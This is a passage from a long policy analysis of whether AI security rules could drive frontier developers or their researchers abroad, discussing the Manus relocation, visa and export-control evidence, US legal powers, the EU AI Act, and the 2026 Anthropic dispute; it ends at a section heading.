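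An inversion needn't change where anyone works. The medical device company Medtronic became Irish in 2015 and kept its operational headquarters in Minneapolis. For security rules, what matters is whether the foreign company is the parent or a subsidiary:

| | American parent, foreign subsidiary | Foreign parent, American subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard for data centres in the United States | Applies | Applies |
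| Duty on American companies and everything they control | Covers the whole group | Covers only the American subsidiary and what it controls |
| Sending controlled technology to the foreign company | Counts as an export | Counts as an export |

A foreign subsidiary therefore helps a developer avoid a rule only if the rule was drafted too narrowly, like the one banks escaped by removing guarantees from their swaps. A foreign parent can avoid more regulation, but only for work done outside the United States. Engineers in California might then need a licence to share controlled technology with their own head office. Federal agencies also generally can't award contracts to companies that fall under the 80% rule.

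### Manus: from China to Singapore to Meta

Butterfly Effect, a much smaller AI start-up, did change countries. It was founded in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. It built Manus on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude.

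In May 2025 Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. The United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI. That summer Butterfly Effect closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and reincorporated in Singapore, which allowed it to avoid those restrictions (China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026)). It seems to have moved largely to get American investment.

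The move worked well at first. By the end of the year Manus reported annual recurring revenue of $100 million, growing by 20% a month (*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*). In late December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion and began adding its technology to Meta's products.

Chinese officials started investigating Meta's deal to buy Manus almost immediately. The commerce authorities reviewed whether it complied with export control and overseas investment rules (Tech Newsday, *China blocks Meta’s $2B AI acquisition, orders deal unwind*, 2026). Regulators summoned the co-founders and reportedly barred them from leaving China (The Independent, *Meta’s $2bn deal to buy AI startup Manus is blocked by China*, 2026).

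On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. Its one-line statement gave no detailed reasons. In *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, Chan, Leung and Chan (2026) thought Beijing was worried about the transfer of advanced technology. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)).

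Gordon (2026) noted in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that four months after the purchase, it was unclear how Meta could undo it. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that by June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing links with Manus. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It said it would also delete data that some users had generated since Meta bought it, but that can't remove whatever Meta's engineers had learned about how Manus worked.

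Reincorporating in Singapore did not protect the sale, because Beijing based its claim on where the technology came from. Beijing could also put pressure on the founders, who were in China, and on Meta, which earned about $18 billion in 2024 from customers there, mostly businesses advertising to people abroad. The founders and Meta might have ignored the same order from a state without that leverage.

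Beijing's intervention was also limited. Officials let Manus leave China in the summer of 2025 and acted only after a large American company bought it. Their order reversed the sale but didn't require Manus to move back.

### Why a frontier developer would find it harder

Manus could move quickly because it rented its computing and used models that other companies had trained, so it needed mainly its staff, its code and a new registration. Its yearly revenue of $100 million would have paid for less than two days of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter of 2026.

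Investors also gave Manus a reason to relocate, because it could not easily raise American capital as a Chinese company. An American developer already has that capital and would risk losing it by leaving.

The US government could copy the Chinese government's reasoning and treat the models of a company that had moved its legal home to Ireland as American because Californians had developed them. It would also have much more warning than the Chinese government, which had to undo a completed sale. A frontier developer would need years to replace its data centres and contracts, and a listed company would have to tell its shareholders about the move.

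## Where AI researchers work and what makes them leave

Chips and contracts keep a frontier developer in the United States, but its staff can still resign and take jobs abroad. Some security rules also push out people who wanted to stay, by restricting who may work on a model.

### Where researchers trained and where they stay

Frontier developers don't publish the nationalities of their staff, so most of the evidence comes from academic conferences. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of these, 59% worked at American institutions, 11% at Chinese ones and 10% in Europe. Only 31% of those at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, while 27% had earned it in China and 11% each in India and Europe. By 2022, the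 Chinese-educated share of top researchers at American organisations had reached 38%, according to KrASIA.

Where someone took their first degree is only a rough guide to their nationality. Someone who graduated in Beijing in 2005 may well be an American citizen by now, in which case a rule on foreign nationals wouldn't apply to them. Such a rule would therefore probably cover well below 69% of staff, the share who took their first degree abroad.

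Most researchers who come to the United States stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 people in the sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. American institutions thus lost about 2.3% of the group a year, during a period of long visa delays and prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government.

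Because the sample has only 100 people, the true share returning to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. The sample also leaves out anyone who had not yet published at the conference in 2019. Those people are mostly younger and more likely to depend on a temporary visa, so they may be more willing to leave.

The United States has had less success attracting new researchers. In 2019, about a third of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China had stayed there. That share rose to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Between 2019 and 2022, American institutions' share of top authors from all countries fell from 59% to 42%, while Chinese institutions' share rose from 11% to 28%. The American decline may be smaller than it appears, because companies that keep their best work secret don't submit it to conferences.

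The country keeps its current researchers but attracts a smaller share of the next generation, a displacement of people rather than data centres. Security policy may not be the main cause, because Chinese graduates who want to work on the most advanced AI now have many places to do so at home, whereas ten years ago they had few.

### How a rule removes people who want to stay

Suppose an Indian engineer works for a developer in San Francisco on an H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire skilled foreigners for a few years. The government then decides that a model's weights and source code need an export licence. What happens next goes roughly like this:

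1. Her employer needs a licence before it can show her the weights or code, even in her own office. American citizens, holders of green cards (permanent residents) and people with asylum don't need one, but she does.
2. While the company waits for an answer, it has to keep her away from the code, the machines that hold the weights, and many of her colleagues' technical conversations.
3. If it has no other work for her, it dismisses her. She then usually has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, or she has to leave the country.

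She never compares salaries or laws in different countries. The rule would no longer apply to her if she became a permanent resident, but American law normally limits people born in any one country to 7% of the green cards available each year. Indians often wait more than a decade for one, although the most distinguished researchers can use a faster route.

Licence requirements can harm a company even when its researchers stay. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and 300 of them need licences. The government grants 240 in time, the company finds other work for 40, and 20 leave. The company has lost 2% of its research staff, and another 4% are doing less useful work than it hired them for.

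A ban by citizenship is harsher than a licence requirement, because the company can't apply for a licence to get around it. The laws on dangerous pathogens included such a ban, while the order Anthropic received in June 2026 required licences.

Vetting also affects citizens. The draft SL5 standard requires staff in the higher tiers to report their foreign contacts and travel. A naturalized American from Shanghai whose parents still live there may have far more to report than a colleague from Ohio. If she doesn't want to discuss her family with a security officer every few months, she can take a job at a company without this requirement, perhaps abroad.

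### Visa limits and jobs abroad

Limits on work visas offer good evidence of what companies do when they can't employ a foreigner at home. In 2004 the yearly cap on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. The economist Britta Glennon studied how American multinationals responded, and NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) summarises her results.

Glennon first compared companies by how heavily they had relied on H-1B workers before the cap tightened. The heavy users increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than the others did. Companies that rely on foreign engineers might have expanded abroad anyway, so she also looked at 2007 and 2008, when the government allocated visas by lottery. Those results are more convincing because luck decided much of the gap between the visas a company applied for and the visas it got. Companies that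 fell short expanded their foreign offices and opened new ones. Each unfilled position led to about 0.3 jobs abroad, a figure Glennon later revised to 0.4.

Most of the jobs went to Canada, India and China. The effect was strongest in companies that do a lot of research and in services that are easy to move abroad. Both descriptions fit AI developers well. Glennon told Quartz that when people were refused American visas, companies often sent them to their offices in Vancouver or Toronto: "In the Canada case, it's likely to be the exact same person".

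An export rule makes it much harder for American companies to keep foreign engineers by moving them to offices abroad. An engineer who can't get a US visa can write the same code in Vancouver. But if she needs an export licence to see the code in San Francisco, moving her to Vancouver doesn't remove the problem, because sending the code there is also an export. Compared with a visa limit, an export rule would probably move fewer jobs to American companies' foreign offices and send more people to foreign rivals.

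In September 2025 President Trump tried to discourage H-1B hiring by raising the cost of a new visa from $2,000–$5,000 to $100,000. A recruiter told Fortune (2025) that employers would pay this for "superstars". Spread over a three-year visa, the fee adds about 3% to the cost of a researcher who earns $1 million a year, but a third to the cost of someone who earns $100,000. Frontier developers could afford it more easily than most employers.

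The $100,000 H-1B visa fee has had little chance to work. One federal judge upheld it in December 2025, but another struck it down on 8 June 2026 as a tax that Congress had never authorised. An appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling, and few employers had ever paid the fee (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). In September the president extended the order imposing the fee for another year, although the government still couldn't collect it (Geo News, 2026, *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year*).

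The order also exempted renewals and foreigners already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers. So the episode provides little evidence about how AI researchers respond to visa costs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been expanding in India, but Geo News links this to changes in how officials screen and process visa applicants, not specifically to the fee.

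### Stem cell scientists after 2001

Scientists have faced a sudden federal restriction before. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and obtaining them involves destroying a human embryo. Scientists could still use private or state money to work on new lines.

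*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect on research output. It tracked every later paper, in the United States and abroad, that cited the most important papers on these cells from before the policy. It did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that was discovered at about the same time and that the policy didn't affect. The comparison suggests that American output fell 35–40% below what it would otherwise have been.

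Most of the shortfall came in 2001–03, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at elite universities, who could find other money, recovered almost completely, but those at other universities did not. The shortfall was also smaller for papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues, so some scientists seem to have kept working on the subject by collaborating with people in countries with looser rules.

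California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) cites a survey by Aaron Levine, then at Princeton University, which found that heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as heads of other biomedical laboratories to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year. But receiving an offer does not mean that a scientist moved, and universities abroad had good reason to recruit in such a fashionable field regardless of US federal policy.

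The addresses on scientists' papers from 1998 to 2008 show that changes in the law had only a small effect on where they moved. Those who moved went mostly to American states that supported the research. California attracted the most because its voters had approved about $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. In Levine's survey, 34% of job offers to stem cell scientists were in California, compared with 11% of offers to other biomedical researchers.

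Output therefore fell much more than the number of scientists did. If AI researchers respond in the same way, counting emigrants will understate the damage from a security rule, because many who stay will work on something else.

Stem cell scientists who lost federal money could turn to California for funding, but no state can give AI researchers access to a model when federal export law forbids it. Researchers who want to escape such a rule have to leave the country or change subject, which is another reason to expect more emigration in AI than in stem cell research.

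*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive policies helped predict which countries these scientists preferred. China also appealed to some American scientists, mostly members of the Chinese diaspora. A rule that bars Chinese nationals from American AI models would affect the people most likely to consider moving to China.

### Pay, chips, colleagues and family

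Researchers who are free to stay have strong professional and family reasons to do so. *The mobility of elite life scientists* (Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin, 2017) studied 10,051 leading scientists. Those with more publications and more government funding were more likely to move, presumably because other universities wanted them. But scientists who had recently won funding were less likely to move, and the quality of their colleagues also mattered. Scientists, especially mothers, moved less when their children were teenagers.

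Shares in an AI company probably have much the same effect as a recent grant. Companies usually hand them over in stages, often over four years, so a researcher with a $4 million award loses $3 million by leaving after the first year but only $1 million by leaving after the third. She keeps the shares she has already received, wherever she lives. Anthropic's stock market listing could therefore make some of its staff more likely to leave, because people who can sell their shares can afford to take a lower-paid job abroad or start their own company.

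Another employer can match a researcher's salary more easily than it can match the computing power of a large developer. Researchers test ideas by training models, and someone who moves to a laboratory with a twentieth of the computing power can run far fewer experiments. Access to computing power probably does more than patriotism to keep ambitious people at the largest American developers, but only if they are allowed to use it. Once a rule bars a foreign researcher from working on a developer's main models, a smaller laboratory that gives her full access to its work becomes much more attractive.

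A researcher who leaves may also draw colleagues after her. If people stay in a job partly because of their colleagues, a team of ten that loses its two best members becomes a worse place to work for the other eight. Baldwin and Krugman's warning about clusters could apply to a single research group, which can break up much faster than an industry.

### Could former staff rebuild a leading laboratory abroad?

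Woodruff, writing for Redwood Research, argued that the knowledge departing staff take with them probably isn't enough to compete with American companies. Anthropic's history suggests that lacking a former employer's model weights is not the main obstacle. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 without OpenAI's models, and within a few years they were competing with it at the frontier. But they did this in San Francisco, with American investors and chips, when training a leading model cost far less.

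Two AI researchers have recently founded laboratories in Europe. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs in Paris. David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Each laboratory raised about $1 billion in the first half of 2026. That is a very large sum for a company with no product, but it would cover only about five days of the payments that Anthropic has committed to make in the year to September 2027.

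These laboratories are an imperfect test because Silver already worked in London and both founders are pursuing alternatives to the language models that made their former employers' products successful. The laboratories show that famous researchers can raise large sums outside the United States, but not yet that anyone can catch up with the leading American developers from there.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and was one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China. He founded the company in 2023, and it raised more than $1 billion. Its Kimi models are now among the best whose weights anyone can download, and many American start-ups build products on them. In December 2026, The Rundown AI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, on two coding tests.

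Yang had trained in the United States but had not been on the staff of a frontier developer, and Moonshot didn't succeed on expertise alone. It could hire plenty of other engineers in China. In February 2026 Anthropic also accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to train its models on Claude's answers, which would have given it some of the benefit of American weights without stealing them.

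Woodruff's claim seems right if the question is whether emigrants could soon overtake the companies they left. They would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and nobody has raised that much for a new laboratory abroad. But a security rule is meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from hostile states, and a foreign laboratory could defeat that purpose without leading the world. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. A rule that sent a few dozen experienced researchers to laboratories like Moonshot could help those laboratories close part of that gap.

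### China's travel limits

China has started preventing its researchers from leaving. On 15 September 2026 it announced exit bans on people officials consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that since early 2026 Chinese authorities had restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By late September, some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that Meta's purchase of Manus had increased officials' fears of losing technology and talent.

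Such limits on leaving China can keep people who are already there, but they make it riskier to move there or to stay after university. Bloomberg suggested that Chinese specialists with global ambitions might have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. A Chinese student finishing a doctorate in Pittsburgh today, with an idea for a company like Moonshot, would have to consider that Beijing might not let them leave again if they went back to start it.

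## Whether a government can block a departure or make its rules reach abroad

China has begun to ban AI researchers from travelling, but the United States does not. American law gives the government power mainly over goods, technology and money. A frontier developer moving from California to Canada would need all three, but the rules in force in late 2026 would let it take more than people tend to assume.

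### Export controls on chips and weights

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require licences for more exports without declaring an emergency or asking Congress. Moving a chip abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps it, as Woodruff noted for Redwood Research.

But a developer could currently ship its chips to Canada without a licence. The licence requirement for advanced chips mostly covers China and other countries under American arms embargoes, as well as much of the Middle East and Central Asia. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of smuggling. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts companies with American headquarters from the requirement in those five countries if the exporter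 files reports. A developer that moved its headquarters to Canada would lose that exemption, so it would need a licence to ship chips to a data centre in Malaysia when an American rival would not.

To stop a move to Canada, the government would have to write a new rule. It could do so quickly, since the November rule took effect the day it was published and the public could comment only afterwards.

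If a developer left its old chips behind and ordered new ones from Taiwan, the government would use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule kept the worldwide scope of this provision for advanced chips. The government could therefore demand a licence for a chip that travels from Taiwan to Canada without entering the United States. It used a version of this provision against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Export law also covers later transfers within a foreign country, so it still applies to chips already in Norway.

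Model weights are less clearly covered. A January 2025 rule created a control category for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the November 2026 rule removed it. Officials can still demand a licence for particular models, as they did with Anthropic in June.

A company would find export controls hard to fight in court. The 2018 act exempts them from the procedures that companies normally use to challenge federal rules, so a developer would have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Its best constitutional argument would be that controls on code and weights restrict free speech. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges decided that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code violated freedom of speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it could. Weights are harder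 to defend as speech, because nobody can read them and a company moving secret weights to Toronto isn't publishing anything. The speech argument doesn't apply to chips, so chip controls are the government's safest option legally.

### Remote access to American data centres

A developer could also move its staff and legal domicile to Canada and keep renting data centres in Texas, so no chips would cross a border. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Commerce Department concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet falls outside export controls.

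The November rule narrows this gap by regulating the chips instead of the connection. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer needs.

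The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so officials could adapt it to cover a company that had left the United States. It still wouldn't cover a foreign company that rents chips in Texas, because those chips were never exported.

The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap. The bill would let the Commerce Department control access over a network by "a foreign person" if the department finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) doesn't limit that term to particular countries, so it could cover a Canadian company that used to be American, although one supporter told the House that it meant people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed, but it wouldn't need their approval.

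The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still with the Senate's banking committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Emergency powers over money and contracts

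The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is broader. Once the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, he can freeze property or block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A company moving to Canada would have to sign leases, open bank accounts and pay suppliers there, and the president could forbid all of it. Woodruff thinks freezing the company's assets would probably cripple it, even if its chips were already abroad. People who break such an order can go to prison.

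The president would need to explain why an American company moving to an ally is a foreign threat. He could argue that hostile states could steal the company's models more easily in Canada. Judges seldom question a president's claim that an emergency exists, but they do check whether IEEPA allows his response. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use the act to ban the video app TikTok, largely because it doesn't let a president restrict "informational materials" or personal communications. A developer could try the same argument for its weights, though the exemption doesn't cover some items already under export control.

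The Supreme Court's 2026 decision that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs is less useful to a developer. Woodruff points out that tariffs are taxes, while an order not to leave would be an outright restriction, which is much closer to what the act describes.

IEEPA also exempts ordinary travel transactions, so the president can't use it to keep researchers in the country. The table below shows how these powers apply to each part of a move to Canada.

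| Part of the move | Rules in late 2026 | What the government could use to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping chips from Texas | No licence needed | A new export rule |
| Buying new chips from Taiwan | No licence needed | A new export rule that covers foreign-made chips |
| Copying weights to Toronto | No general control on weights | A new control, or an order about particular models |
| Renting American data centres from Toronto | Not treated as an export of chips | The Remote Access Security Act, if it passes, or IEEPA |
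| Moving money and signing leases | Allowed | IEEPA, after declaring an emergency |
| Staff resigning and emigrating | Allowed | Neither law; export rules limit only what they may share |

Woodruff is right that the government has enough power to stop a whole company from leaving. But nearly every entry in the last column requires a new decision by officials, so the outcome depends largely on whether they would want to make it.

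### Would officials use these powers?

The American government has tried once to limit how much computing power its companies could put abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. It divided countries into three tiers. According to TrendForce, which credits the think tank CSIS, American companies had to keep at least 50% of their AI computing power in the United States and at least 75% in the United States and other top-tier countries. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* shows that the 75% minimum applied to companies that used a general authorisation to build in middle-tier countries.

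The quota would have allowed a lot of building abroad. A developer with 3 gigawatts of data centres, all in the United States, could have added another 3 gigawatts in Norway before reaching the limit. But the quota would have stopped a gradual departure about halfway. In the earlier example, a developer decides to put every new site in Canada, but sites already under construction at home supply all its growth for the first two years. In the third year its compute doubles again, with all the new capacity in Canada. Half its compute is then abroad, and the quota would have begun to restrict it.

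The Biden administration also accepted that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that cloud companies would choose sites for cheap power and financial incentives, whatever the government's security priorities.

The quota never took effect. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule repealed it. The quota shows that some officials wanted to keep AI compute in the United States, but also that companies and allies could defeat them.

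The Trump administration then became more lenient about chips. It backed large data centres in the Gulf, and in January 2026 it set out conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. One condition, published in the Federal Register, limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

Woodruff doesn't think this leniency would extend to a developer that wanted to leave. When Nvidia sells chips abroad, the profits and many of the jobs stay in America, and the government can tighten the rules later. It would be much harder to make a company come back. This argument seems persuasive for a sudden departure, which would dominate the news and embarrass the president. It is less persuasive for another data centre in Norway, because the government has repeatedly allowed or encouraged American companies to build abroad.

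President Trump seemed to reverse that policy on 20 November 2026. He told reporters that companies could build data centres in other countries, but that "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them", according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He also said that his administration would not allow a proposed data centre in Finland, since China would otherwise "take all of them". The day before, the Commerce Department had exempted American companies from its new licence requirement in five countries.

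According to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026), Trump gave no details of how he would enforce the policy and hadn't yet told his officials about it. He would probably need Congress, since the Supreme Court had just refused to let him use emergency powers to impose tariffs. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so even Congress couldn't tax chips on their way to Finland, but it could tax the companies' foreign profits or buildings.

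Such a tax wouldn't have to be large to work. In the earlier break-even example, a security rule that costs 2% makes it worthwhile to build a new data centre abroad, but the company gains only 0.7% of the site's yearly cost. A 1% tax would therefore be enough to make the company build at home instead.

The Senate had meanwhile approved a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and sent it to the House. The bill could also keep data centres in the country without the risk of punishing companies that build abroad to serve foreign customers.

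The threat of a tax has made it riskier to shift new investment abroad, but a company deciding where to build in late 2026 couldn't know by how much.

### Rules that follow a company abroad

A government can try to regulate a company wherever it goes instead of stopping it from leaving. Such extraterritorial rules need some connection to the country that makes them, usually the company's nationality, the inputs it uses or the market it sells to.

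A rule based on nationality covers a country's own citizens and companies anywhere in the world. In October 2022, for example, the United States required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. A similar rule for AI would still apply to an American researcher who moved to Toronto, but not to her Indian colleague. A company could escape the rule by acquiring a foreign parent, if the tax rules and the government allowed it.

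A rule based on inputs covers anyone who uses something the country controls. The foreign direct product rule works this way, so it would still apply to a developer that had cut every other tie with the United States but needed chips made with American technology. The rule could also make good security a condition of getting chips. But every use of this power gives foreign companies a reason to find other suppliers, as European satellite manufacturers did.

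The EU's AI Act reaches foreign companies through the EU market. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model there, whether or not the company has an office in the EU. A foreign provider generally has to appoint a representative in the EU. The Act places extra duties on providers of models it treats as posing systemic risk, mostly those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers have to test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

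A developer can't escape the EU's rules by training in Texas, and an American developer that moved to Canada would still have to follow them. A threat to leave Europe is therefore less useful than it sounds, unless the company is also willing to give up its European customers.

### The Brussels effect

Sometimes a company applies the EU's rules to all its customers because running two versions of a product would cost more. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar Abiri relied on, named this the Brussels effect. She expects it when a large market has strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, when the rules cover something that can't easily move out of reach, and when companies can't cheaply separate that market from the rest.

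A consumer market such as the EU, with its 450 million people, is a good target for regulation because it stays in place when a developer moves its training run. Privacy law provides some support for the theory. In 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new privacy law to its customers worldwide.

But technology companies have become better at treating Europe separately. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months later than in the US, and Apple delayed its AI features on iPhones there by several months. Both blamed European regulation. An AI developer could similarly sell its newest model everywhere else and offer Europeans an older one.

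Suppose the imaginary developer with a $50 billion budget would have to spend $5 billion a year on security to keep selling in Europe. It would do so if its European profit before that expense were $8 billion a year, but would leave the market if that profit were only $3 billion. If a separate, weaker model for Europeans would satisfy the regulator for $1 billion, the developer would choose that in both cases, and its best model would be no safer.

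The size of the penalty also matters. The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $68 billion, the maximum fine would be roughly $2 billion. A company that thought only about money might prefer paying the fine to spending $5 billion on security. The European Commission can also order a model off the market, which is probably the stronger threat.

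### When a rule on sales can prevent theft

A rule on sales works best against harms that happen when people use a product. Someone can steal a model's weights months earlier, while the company is still training the model and has nothing to sell.

A sales rule can still reach that risk if it makes access to the market depend on how the company behaved during training. For example, a government could refuse to admit any model whose developer hadn't kept the weights in a secure building since training began. This would require several things:

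- The developer wants to sell that model, or one built from it, in the country.
- The developer knows about the condition before training starts.
- Inspectors can check the foreign site, or trust somebody who has.
- Losing the market would cost the developer more than the security does.

The nature of weight security favours such rules, because a company can't protect a model's weights only for Europeans, though it can switch off a product feature for them alone. If the same model serves customers in Paris and Chicago, any protection of its weights covers both groups.

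The rule fails when the company keeps its most dangerous model for its own use. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, and it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Losing market access is also a weak threat to a developer that gives its weights away, since it has little revenue to lose. Even when the rule applies, the penalty comes after a theft and can't undo it. A government that wants to inspect a training run in progress needs power over the site or the chips, or an agreement with the country where they are.

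### Why countries find it hard to coordinate

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a contest in which governments use rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to promote their own interests, while companies try to influence those rules. Differences between countries' rules encourage arbitrage, but they also fragment the market and make it more expensive for companies to work across borders. This may push countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, though Lancieri expects conflicting interests and high stakes to obstruct those clubs and push countries towards isolation.

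A simple game, which is not Lancieri's and uses invented numbers, shows how a club could help. Two allied countries each host AI work worth 10 units. If one has strict security rules and the other has lax ones, work worth 4 units moves to the lax country. Model theft harms both countries equally, wherever it happens. Each loses 2 units if both are strict, 5 if only one is, and 6 if neither is.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
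|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 9 |
| A is lax | A gets 9, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Each country does better with lax rules whatever the other does, so both choose lax rules and get 4. If both were strict, they would get 8, which they would both prefer.

Now suppose that a strict country can restrict a lax partner's access to chips or customers, leaving the partner 3 units worse off. If A is strict, B gets 6 from lax rules and 8 from strict ones, so the club is stable once it exists. But it is difficult to start, because if both countries are lax, the first to become strict gets 1 instead of 4.

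The United States has tried to overcome this with threats. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. That might make a government inspect its data centres more carefully. The 2025 tiers were closer to a club, but Washington chose the members. Norway was in the top tier, but its NATO allies Poland and Portugal were not. Governments are unlikely to adopt costly security rules to belong to a club that another country can exclude them from without explanation.

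### The costs of locking companies in

A power to stop companies from leaving could discourage founders from starting them in the United States. Suppose a founder sees a 5% chance that her company will badly want to leave, and expects that being blocked would cost it 40% of its value. The power then reduces the expected value of starting in America by 2%. That is small compared with the advantages of American capital and chips, and most founders probably wouldn't think about it. But it could change the decision of someone with good offers in London and Toronto, and a founder who has seen Beijing reverse the sale of Manus may put the risk higher than 5%.

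Using the power against a move to an ally would also damage the alliance. Woodruff accepts this, but notes that the United States has often pressured its allies, for example by using sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran. An EU law forbids European companies from obeying some of those sanctions, but most large ones left Iran anyway. AI may be different because Washington needs its allies' help. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the United States treated a data centre in the Netherlands as a hostile act, the Dutch government would have less reason to enforce American policy on ASML's sales to China.

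The most serious objection is that a president could abuse the power. Export controls and emergency orders need no vote in Congress, and judges defer heavily to presidents on national security. One reason Woodruff gives for leaving is that the government is using its power to punish the company. In that case, the officials deciding whether the company could leave would be the ones it was trying to escape. Frontier developers can't credibly threaten to leave now, so they would lose little bargaining power at first. They would lose more in the 2030s if other countries had built enough data centres by then to make leaving realistic.

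Congress could reduce these dangers by letting the government block only the dangerous part of a departure, which is moving chips or weights to a site that fails a published security standard. The company would get a quick hearing before a judge, and it could still change its legal domicile, hire abroad or move to a site that meets the standard. Such a move would cause little leakage, because the weights would be about as well protected abroad as at home. But the government would lose some control over the company, and officials who wanted the power for that control would probably oppose the limits.

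## The 2026 US order against Anthropic and Europe's offer to host the company

Anthropic spent much of 2026 in conflict with the US government, which could stop it from leaving the country. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February, and in June the Commerce Department ordered it to keep its two newest models away from foreigners. After each dispute, European politicians suggested that Anthropic move to Europe. The episode is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether security rules drive a frontier developer abroad.

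### The Pentagon's blacklisting

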